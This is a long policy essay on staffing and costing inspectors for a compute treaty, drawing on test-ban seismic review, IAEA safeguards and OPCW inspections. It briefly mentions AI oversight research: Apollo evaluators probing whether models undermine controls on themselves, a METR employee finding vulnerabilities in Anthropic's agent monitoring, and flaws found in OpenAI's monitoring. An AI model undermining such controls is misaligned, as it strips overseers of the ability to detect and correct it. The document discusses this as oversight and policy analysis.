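Most of the stations measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans or the air. Software compares the signal's average strength over a short recent period with its average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software logs a detection with a time, a direction and a guess at the type of wave. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth) puts the share of false detections as high as 90%.

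Computers in Vienna then group detections from different stations into events. Seismic waves travel at roughly known speeds, so if several stations register a wave at intervals that fit those speeds, the software can calculate a single place and time for its source. It issues three automatic lists of events, about one, four and six hours after the data come in, and the later lists use data from more stations.

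Analysts start from the third list. They look at the recorded waves, delete events that the software assembled from noise, and correct the times and wave types. They also search for events that the software missed, then check the quality of the result. Real events that enough stations recorded go into the Late Event Bulletin. A smaller set that meets stricter rules, including detection by at least three of the network's primary stations, goes into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) gives the target for issuing the Reviewed Event Bulletin as ten days now and two days once the treaty is in force.

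These analysts review alarms and also search data that raised no alarm. They search where they expect to find something, so this is not a random audit.

### What analysts add, correct and discard

*Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* (Graham and Le Bras) reports that analysts discarded about 43% of the events on the third automatic list between 2000 and 2020. They added about 20% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin themselves. So for every 100 automatic events, they kept 57 and added about 14. For the stricter Reviewed Event Bulletin, they discarded 50% of the automatic events and added 17% of the bulletin's events, but some of the discarded events were real and too small to qualify.

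The software found about 80% of the events on the analysts' own list, the same detection rate as the hypothetical compute monitor. Its false alarms were far less of a burden because earthquakes are much more common than treaty violations.

The share of events that analysts add depends on the counting method. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) covers the years 2010 to 2022. When the researchers matched events by identification number, they found that analysts had added 27% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin, or about 36 a day. When they compared the events themselves, the share rose to 36%, probably because an analyst can correct an automatic event so heavily that it no longer resembles the original. A compute inspectorate that publishes such a figure should state which method it used.

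Most of the added events were small, with magnitudes around 3.5. But Wang and colleagues also describe a magnitude 4.4 event near Chile, larger than North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which measured 4.1. Eight seismic stations detected the Chile event, but the software got the wave type wrong at almost all of them. It put the event on its first list and then dropped it from the next two, and analysts had to restore it.

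The software detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Analysts added about 168,000 events between 2010 and 2022, none of which was a known nuclear test. Their work still matters, because a state that knew the network overlooked small events could plan a smaller test. But nobody can count the tests that better monitoring has deterred, so the benefit for the treaty's purpose is much harder to measure than the benefit for the earthquake catalogue.

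Analysts also spend a great deal of time refining the details of real events. By Graham and Le Bras's figures, analysts changed the time of 47% of the detections behind reviewed events and the wave type of 32%. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted six kinds of correction at the network's main seismic arrays in 2023, which add up to about 443,000, or 1,200 a day. These corrections matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, and a timing error of a few seconds can move an event's estimated location by tens of kilometres. Reviewers at a compute inspectorate would have a similar task, since a visit is of little use until someone has worked out which chips to examine and for which hours.

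Analysts for the Reviewed Event Bulletin look for every earthquake, mine blast and volcanic eruption, so they find real events all day. This probably protects them from the low-prevalence effect. If they searched only for nuclear tests, they would almost never find one, since only six of the roughly 815,000 events in the bulletin from 2000 to 2024 were known nuclear tests, or about one in 136,000. A compute inspectorate could copy this approach by asking reviewers to work out what each unusual record was, rather than only whether it was a violation.

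### A better automatic list

The older software missed nearly a third of events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of those it reported were spurious. NET-VISA, which Arora and his colleagues began developing in 2009, replaces the step that groups detections into events. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first term on the right measures how plausible a set of events is before anyone looks at the data. It depends on how often events occur, how large they tend to be and where they have happened before. For location, the system gives 99.9% of the weight to the historical pattern and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe, so it can still recognise an explosion in a place with no earthquakes.

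The second term measures how well those events would explain what the stations recorded. For each station, the model estimates the chance of detecting a wave from an event of a given size, depth and distance. It can therefore count a missing detection as evidence against an event, which older methods typically did not do. If three stations each had a 90% chance of detecting a proposed event, the chance that all three would miss it is one in a thousand (0.1³), so three missing detections count heavily against it. The software proposes events, adjusts them, reassigns detections between them and deletes any that explain the data less well than noise would.

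A system trained on earthquakes could dismiss a nuclear test in a region with few earthquakes. For North Korea's 2013 test, which had a magnitude of 4.9, the unusual location had little effect, contributing about −13 to a score of over 800. The same penalty would matter more for a much smaller explosion, which would leave less evidence.

On seven days of data not used for training, NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the old software without reporting more false ones. Arora (2013) reported a similar gain when NET-VISA ran continuously at the data centre, with missed events falling by a factor of two to three.

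These tests probably understate the gain because they treated the analysts' bulletin as the truth, so a real event that the software found and the analysts missed counted as an error. Arora and colleagues found such events in the continental United States by checking against a more comprehensive American catalogue. In another trial, the data centre showed analysts 116 further suggestions from NET-VISA for three days they had already reviewed. The analysts accepted 42 as real, so the old software and the people reviewing its output had both missed an average of at least 14 events a day. Only six of the 42 were strong enough for the stricter bulletin.

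Adoption of NET-VISA was slow. Since January 2018, analysts have used it as a second check after going through the old list. In 2025, 16 years after the project began, the member states' technical working group approved it as the new starting point for analysts' work.

Part of the delay came from mismatches with existing practice. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (*NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, 2023) found that the system formed some events that broke the bulletin's rules, and that enforcing those rules reduced its performance by 5%. The system also retrained itself every week on analysts' recent decisions, and experts worried that a faulty round of training could disrupt daily operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues instead trained it on about ten years of data (*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*). The share of reference events it matched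 rose only from 77% to 78%, but the longer record should make its behaviour more stable. The working group approved this version.

### Whether analysts' work fell

The data centre compared both automatic lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019. The last row of the table combines the share of unmatched entries with the length of NET-VISA's list, which was about 16% longer.

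| | Old software | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events that the software had found | 70% | 86% |
| Automatic entries not in the reviewed bulletin | 56% | 53% |
| Such entries, per 100 entries on the old list | 56 | 61 |

NET-VISA missed 55% fewer events, so analysts have less searching to do. But an analyst who started from its list would have about 9% more entries to discard or set aside. Analysts would also still have to correct most of the wrong times and wave types, because NET-VISA takes its detections from the old station software.

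Analysts' total workload has risen. Qorbani and colleagues report that the number of events grew much faster than the number of analysts up to 2023. At least 20% of the workload exceeded the unit's capacity, and the unit often needed two outside helpers. They attribute the growth to better station coverage and better software, including NET-VISA. They also mention that infrasound, the low-frequency sound that stations pick up from volcanoes and explosions, takes a lot of time to analyse. The figures don't show how much work each of these factors caused, but they don't support cutting reviewers as soon as a better monitor is introduced.

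Long after 2018, people were still finding many of the events that the automatic system missed. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh attribute about 17% of the final bulletin to searches for missed events. They also point out that the misses follow consistent patterns of size and region, so engineers can see where the automatic system is weak. A compute inspectorate would get the same benefit if it recorded each violation that reviewers found and the monitor missed.

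Staff limits have also shaped what counts as an official event. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos say that the rules for the official bulletin date from an earlier experiment and were meant partly to limit analysts' workload. In 2002, those rules excluded 4% of the events in the less strict Late Event Bulletin. By 2022, they excluded 26%. The network had become better at recording small events, and rules written when it had fewer stations excluded more of them.

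### Three inspections or seven

Even a reviewed event may remain ambiguous. After the analysts finish, software screens out events that are clearly natural or otherwise not nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect it to screen out 32% of reviewed events, to skip 35% because they are too small and to lack enough data on 19%. The software would examine the remaining 14% but be unable to rule them out. The Reviewed Event Bulletin grew by about 37,000 events a year between 2021 and 2024, so about 14 events a day would fall into this last group. Nearly all are surely earthquakes, but the organisation leaves that judgement to governments.

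Governments cannot yet send inspectors to investigate a suspected nuclear test under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* explains that on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and that the organisation's Executive Council must approve each request. Inspectors therefore cannot check President Trump's accusation, made at the end of 2025, that Russia and China had tested in secret. Both countries say they observe a moratorium. For now, inspectors only practise, and about 250 experts gathered in Namibia in November 2026 for the third full exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

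When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests in the early 1960s, the main obstacle was the number of inspection visits to allow. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, would accept no more than three.

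Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding the right one with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve those odds, but most tremors would still go uninspected. Seismologists could help estimate the odds, but seismology could not determine how much risk of a secret test was acceptable in exchange for ending the known tests.

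The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because it left underground testing legal, which both superpowers continued for decades.

Negotiators of a compute treaty will face the same kind of choice when they decide how many visits to allow and how many chip-hours may go unexplained. A statistician can tell them that a monthly sample of 300 clean records almost rules out one large training run. Whether that is enough depends on how much they fear such a run and how much intrusion they will accept at their own sites.

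### Cameras and seals at nuclear sites

The IAEA uses machines to avoid repeating inspectors' work. Once inspectors have measured a store of nuclear material, they seal the containers and leave cameras running. If the seals stay intact and the images show no unexplained movement, the earlier measurement still holds.

Somebody has to review the images. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, nearly all of which show an unchanged room. At one second per picture, a reviewer would need about 29 hours to check a year of pictures from one camera. Review software can skip pictures in which nothing moves, and researchers have been training machine-learning systems to recognise objects such as fuel containers.

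If such a system excluded 95% of the pictures from review, review time would fall from 29 hours to about an hour and a half. This saving is hypothetical, not measured, and assumes that the excluded pictures contain nothing important. Checking a random 1% of the excluded pictures would take another 17 minutes, but would probably miss a container leaving the room if only one picture showed it.

Inspectors still have to visit facilities to measure the material initially, check or replace seals, and repair cameras. If the lights fail and a camera records an hour of darkness, they may have to measure the material again. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the agency's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of just over two per facility.

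This method would suit chips that a treaty had ordered a state to switch off. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and film the doors, and the state would have to explain any movement or broken seal. The method would be much less useful for chips in use, since a row of racks looks the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Chemical plants and the unused challenge inspection

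The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors to monitor a large civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts plants by the risk of what they make. The few sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals get the closest attention. The OPCW chooses which of the far more numerous lower-risk plants to inspect through a weighted lottery that takes account of geography and what it knows about each plant.

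The Convention also limits how many of these lower-risk plants inspectors may visit in one country each year:

maximum visits = 3 + 5% of the country's declared plants, but never more than 20

A country with 100 such plants can receive 8 visits a year, or 8% of them. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or 2%. If every plant in the larger country is equally likely to be chosen each year, a given plant has an 82% chance of going uninspected for ten years. If a compute treaty copied this formula, individual sites would be least likely to be inspected in the countries with the most data centres. The random selection is worth copying, but the cap should grow with the number of chips.

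Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule favours the member requesting the inspection, yet no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such rights go unused when a great power backs the suspected state. A government may also hesitate because it would have to reveal its intelligence, or because an inspection that found nothing would clear the suspect and embarrass the accuser.

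### A proposed inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their advice on an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors in 47% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. Because the database counts what negotiators agreed to, these figures don't measure whether the mechanisms caught anyone cheating.

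Based on this, they propose a new AI inspectorate. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and follow up on anomalies elsewhere. A serious enough anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger would avoid the diplomatic problem only if its false-alarm rate were very low. In the million-chip example, which produces 5.6 million records a month, a trigger that wrongly reacted to one permitted record in 100,000 would send out 56 inspection teams a month. It would make more sense to trigger a visit when unexplained chip-hours at one site passed an agreed total. Governments would then argue about that total when they negotiated the treaty, much as they argued in 1963 over whether to allow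 three visits or seven.

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to look for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, because a banned missile was too big to hide. Forbidden training produces no such object, and although it uses electricity and moves data, so does permitted work. A government running a secret project would also change its behaviour to avoid detection, unlike the earthquakes in test-ban data. The 17% to 36% of events that test-ban analysts add is therefore evidence that people can find what software misses, but not an estimate of how often they would find a disguised training run.

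On dual use, the chemical parallel is stronger than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest, because much of the OPCW's industrial work concerns chemicals with civilian purposes. They consider dual use a harder problem for AI because sarin has no civilian purpose, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Phosgene, however, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors deal with such chemicals by checking quantities and declared uses, and a ceiling on computation would work the same way. The comparison fails if the treaty requires inspectors to judge whether a model is dangerous, because no test can settle that in the way a chemist's test identifies phosgene.

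There is still little direct experience with AI monitoring. Two outside researchers, one from the safety organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026 and found gaps, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review was voluntary, and the researchers did not verify OpenAI's fixes.

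The pace of technological change may be the hardest difference to manage. NET-VISA can learn from ten years of data because seismic waves travel through the Earth much as they did a decade ago. Ten-year-old records from AI data centres would be almost useless for recognising today's workloads. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If a compute inspectorate took 16 years to approve a better monitor, as the test-ban organisation did, AI would have gone through 8 to 32 of these cycles.

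## Recruiting, paying and keeping specialist inspectors

The technology that inspectors would examine changes every 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate needs people who have recently worked on large AI systems. AI companies want the same people and pay them several times what arms inspectors earn. A shortage of recruits could therefore limit a compute treaty as much as weak automated monitoring would.

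### Four kinds of skill

Inspectors would have to read training code, interpret chip measurements, examine hardware and interview staff. Few people do more than one of these well.

Reading training code is probably the scarcest skill. Many programmers can follow the code of a small training run, but far fewer have trained a model across thousands of chips, where companies write their own software to divide the model among machines and recover from crashes. Most people with that experience work for the companies the treaty would monitor.

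Interpreting chip measurements takes skill in signal processing and statistics, which many engineers at power companies and in engineering faculties have. These engineers lack practice with AI workloads, but they could probably get it within months if the inspectorate had its own chips on which they could run training and inference and compare the readings.

A technician can learn in weeks to count chips and check serial numbers. Finding out whether someone has altered a chip, or the built-in software that controls it, is harder and requires a specialised laboratory. People who can do this often work for chip makers or intelligence services, which makes them awkward candidates for a neutral inspectorate.

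Many auditors, police officers and nuclear inspectors are skilled interviewers, but an interviewer who doesn't understand the answers is easy to mislead. Pairing an experienced interviewer with an engineer would help. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says such conversations are valuable because employees tell outside researchers what they are missing.

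The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates what can happen when skilled people have too little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

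### What existing inspectorates spend

The three organisations from the previous section give a rough idea of the cost of inspection. The figures below are approximate and are for the early to mid-2020s.

| Organisation | Yearly budget | Inspectors | Budget per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, nuclear safeguards only | about €150 million | about 280 | about €540,000 |
| OPCW, all activities | about €80 million | about 100 | about €800,000 |
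| CTBTO, all activities | about $130 million | no standing inspectorate | none |

The IAEA's safeguards budget comes to about €50,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 verification activities a year. If inspectors each work 200 days a year, that budget is about €2,700 for each day an inspector works.

These figures are averages, and one extra inspection would cost much less. The IAEA's budget also pays for cameras, seals, laboratories and the analysts who study satellite images, and one verification activity may take far longer than another. The OPCW's figure is even less precise, because its budget also covers work such as helping members prepare for a chemical attack. The CTBTO spends its money on stations, data and analysts, and cannot send inspectors until its treaty is in force.

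Still, the averages are useful for planning. The IAEA spends the equivalent of about $600,000 per inspector, and perhaps a sixth of that is the inspector's pay.

### Treaty pay and industry pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They point out that arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private employers, whereas industry would also want to hire AI inspectors.

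The lower range looks about right. The IAEA usually hires inspectors at the United Nations grades P-3 and P-4, where base pay starts at roughly $65,000 and $80,000, and adds a supplement for the cost of living in Vienna. Inspectors generally pay no income tax on these earnings, so they are worth more than the same salary at a company.

The upper range is harder to check because much of an AI engineer's pay comes as shares. In 2025, Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers often listed salaries starting above $300,000 before shares, which makes $500,000 plausible for a senior engineer. The $3 million figure probably describes a small group whom a treaty inspectorate doesn't need. Inspectors have to recognise a large training run, which takes less talent than designing a better one.

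An engineer who could earn $500,000 would give up about three quarters of it to become an inspector, even at the top of the treaty's pay range. Some people would accept this because they think the work matters, but an inspectorate that relied on them alone would struggle to fill a hundred posts.

### Pricing the example

The hypothetical monitor needs 51 reviewers for its alarms and 50 auditors to examine 1% of the records that raised no alarm. The table shows the cost of employing these 101 people at $100,000 each, a typical treaty salary, and at $500,000, the bottom of the frontier range. Both totals include another $500,000 per person for overheads, roughly what the IAEA spends per inspector beyond pay.

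| Yearly cost | At $100,000 each | At $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of 51 alarm reviewers | $5.1 million | $25.5 million |
| Pay of 50 auditors | $5.0 million | $25.0 million |
| Overheads | $50.5 million | $50.5 million |
| Total | $60.6 million | $101.0 million |

Paying five times as much raises the total by only two thirds, because overheads make up most of the lower total. The estimate for overheads may be too high, since people who work only on records need secure computers but few flights and no nuclear laboratories. If overheads were equal to pay, the lower total would be about $20 million.

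The example covers about 17,500 chips. If each costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, and lasts five years, the data centres cost $875 million, or $175 million a year. The inspectors would add 35% to that annual cost at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one. Even the $20 million version would add more than a tenth, which is a lot to ask of governments or companies.

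Alarm review scales much worse than random audits. For a state with a million declared chips, it would take nearly 3,000 reviewers, more than ten times the number of IAEA inspectors. At the lower salary, they would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or 18% of the yearly cost of the data centres. The 22 auditors who would probably catch a 10^25-operation run would cost $13 million a year, or a little over 0.1% of the data centres' yearly cost.

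An inspectorate could therefore afford to pay its auditors like frontier engineers. Raising the pay of those 22 people from $100,000 to $500,000 would cost less than $9 million a year. Even if auditors also missed 90% of what the monitor missed, and the inspectorate therefore needed 156 of them, they would cost $156 million at the higher salary, or about 1.6% of the yearly cost of the data centres. Paying 3,000 alarm reviewers at that rate would cost $3 billion, so most of them would have to be less specialised staff who could pass difficult cases to a few experts.

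### Six researchers at Anthropic and six at OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies let outside researchers work in-house as "embedded evaluators", with access to models and records that outsiders normally don't see. These arrangements give some evidence on staffing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it matters that evaluators work inside AI developers. Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A compute inspectorate would have the same reason to want access during a training run, because inspectors can learn little from a finished model about how many chips trained it.

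Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors.

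The terms differ considerably. Some of the details about Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and some of those about OpenAI come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Both articles relay TechCrunch reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions of agreed models, for agreed periods |
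| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No prior approval | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| What the company may keep back | Customer data, legally privileged information, some details of model design | Information whose release is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property |

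In both cases the evaluators can tell the public about the limits on their work. METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to the rule quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An inspector could work with this rule for facts that leave traces in code or logs, but it would be a serious obstacle if the only evidence of a hidden training run was an engineer's word.

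Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Von Arx objects that none of the four organisations assessing OpenAI can read its internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

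For a treaty, OpenAI's right to choose the models, periods and employees would be the larger problem. A state hiding a forbidden run would offer inspectors only the months when it was complying and engineers who didn't know about the run. Anthropic's terms are closer to what inspectors would need, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily, and a treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access that the inspected party could not withdraw.

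### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents.

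The arithmetic supports him if the task is to review everything. Six people with 120 hours a month each would have 2,880 hours in four months. At 6 hours per alarm, they could examine 480 alarms, or about 12% of those that the hypothetical monitor, which covers only 17,500 chips, would raise in that time.

Six evaluators can do much better at testing a specific claim. Suppose a company states that none of its training jobs broke a certain rule. If the evaluators draw 480 jobs at random from the complete list, recognise every violation they see and find none, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the jobs broke the rule. If the company has chosen which models and periods they may examine, the result does not apply to the rest.

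Apollo Research has proposed that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's stated safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Small teams can find faults. In early 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But finding faults in the places someone had time to check is no evidence that the other places are sound. In security audits of large organisations, Krell has seen two auditors report real problems in the areas they reached and everyone mistakenly treat the rest as safe.

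Krell also concedes that six researchers are a pilot, but says he would rather have them than not. He would judge the pilot by whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable, which seems fair. A pilot can establish which records evaluators need and how long each check takes. Within a few months, an embedded team could replace the assumed 6 hours per alarm with a measured figure.

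### Who pays the inspectors

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Goodfire, one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI, studies the inner workings of AI models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an inspectorate could not let its inspectors receive such offers from the companies they inspect.

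METR raises money from outside instead. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million, secured over six months. That would pay for about 118 inspector-years at the IAEA's average of $600,000 per inspector-year.

Outside funding does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company still controls access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year may soften a criticism without being asked. One case is some evidence against this worry, though it can't establish how companies usually react to criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated AI research, and five months later Anthropic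 gave METR closer access than any other evaluator.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation of OpenAI is not independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but inspections under a treaty would have to meet the same standard. Inspectors should get their authority from the treaty, and the inspected state should have no vote on what they publish.

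A treaty body would have a different problem with its funders. International organisations get most of their money from member states, in shares that rise with national income. Under the United Nations' scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If a compute treaty used the same scale, the two states with the most at stake would supply over 40% of the money, and either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late.

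A yearly fee on each declared chip, paid in advance, would reduce this risk and make the budget grow with the number of chips. For the million-chip state, 22 auditors at the higher salary would cost $22 per chip, too little to give a state much reason to hide a $50,000 chip. A fee that also covered 3,000 alarm reviewers at the lower salary would be about $1,800 per chip, and states would resist that much more strongly.

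### Nationality and espionage

States can usually object to individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency had to continue with others. A compute inspectorate would be more vulnerable to this tactic because fewer of its inspectors would be able to assess a frontier training run, and a few objections could remove most of them. The treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject each year, or treat repeated rejections as a refusal to cooperate.

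Rules meant to make teams neutral could cause a similar shortage. The nuclear test-ban treaty bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from on-site inspection teams. Under such a rule, if the United States accused China of secret training, the team could not include American or Chinese engineers. Most of the people who have trained frontier models are in those two countries. The inspectorate would need to build expertise in other countries years before the first accusation, perhaps by letting engineers there practise on the inspectorate's own chips.

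Another approach is to include inspectors from both sides. An American and a Chinese engineer could read the same code and write separate findings, so that each government hears from someone it trusts. This would make a finding harder to dismiss, though each engineer might face pressure from home to disagree.

Host states will worry that inspectors are spies, and they can cite precedents. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An inspector at an AI data centre could do damage without listening equipment, by remembering how a rival made training more efficient.

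METR, which already has to protect secrets of this kind, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This limits what one careless or disloyal person can reveal, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to check that person's judgement. That matters for a treaty, because an accusation might be based on an inspector's judgement.

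The inspectorate would become a target for spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A treaty body that held job logs from several rival states would attract far more capable attackers, so it should copy as few of the logs as possible and read the rest on the host's computers.

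### Seven years of service

The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years of service. The rule brings in new people and stops anyone from making a career there, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it causes a brain drain and that an AI inspectorate should learn from it.

Under a seven-year limit on service, an inspectorate of 101 people has to replace at least 14 a year, even if nobody leaves early. If a recruit takes six months to become useful, about seven of the 101 are in training at any time. High salaries elsewhere could easily cause more turnover than the limit. If inspectors left for industry after three years on average, the inspectorate would have to replace 34 a year and would have about 17 in training at any time.

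Long service is also worth less in AI than in chemistry. An engineer who last trained a large model seven years ago would recognise little of how companies do it now. Knowing how operators hide things, and how to question them, stays useful much longer. An inspectorate could therefore drop the limit on total service and move inspectors to a different company or country every two years or so, before they become too friendly with the people they inspect. It could also let engineers return to industry temporarily to update their skills.

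An inspector who hopes to join a company next year may hesitate to report it this year, and may take other companies' secrets to the new job. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former inspectors may not work for any company they inspected. Since an engineer might give up $500,000 or more by waiting a year, the inspectorate would probably have to pay for the delay. Paying 14 leavers a year's salary would cost $1.4 million at $100,000 each (about 2% of the lower total in the example) or $7 million at $500,000 each (about 7% of the higher total).

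## Adding reviewers, retraining the monitor or replacing it

An inspectorate that can afford 50 more people should hire them only if they would find violations that better software would not find more cheaply. The case for hiring them rests on four premises:

1. The monitor's misses follow a pattern, so inspectors know where to look.
2. Inspectors can get evidence that the monitor's sensors do not record.
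3. Violations last long enough for a sample of records to include part of them.
4. The inspectorate can find enough people who would recognise a violation.

If inspectors can describe a pattern in the training runs the monitor misses, software can probably learn it too. If the monitor keeps missing slow runs at night, for instance, engineers could retrain it on examples of such runs instead of hiring night-time auditors. But retraining cannot help if the sensors register no difference between the missed runs and permitted work. A person who reads the code might still detect those runs.

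The operator supplies most of the extra evidence and can fake logs and coach engineers, so the second premise is weak for documents and interviews. It is much stronger for evidence that the inspected state does not control, such as a chip count or a meter that inspectors installed.

Violations may also get shorter. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to make dangerous training possible with less and less computation. The 22 auditors in the million-chip example had a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations, which leaves about 54,000 records. If an equally dangerous run needed only a hundredth of the computation, it would leave about 540 records, and the same auditors would have a 3% chance of catching it. Raising that chance back to 95% would take about 2,200 auditors.

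Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture. Checking AI systems is a new specialty within that group. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting on the subject attended by over 100 researchers and engineers. A treaty could plausibly recruit 22 experts from these groups, but not 3,000.

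The premises still support using a few dozen auditors who look for large runs and rely on evidence the operator cannot easily fake, but they give little support to a large staff of alarm reviewers.

### Retraining and where its labels come from

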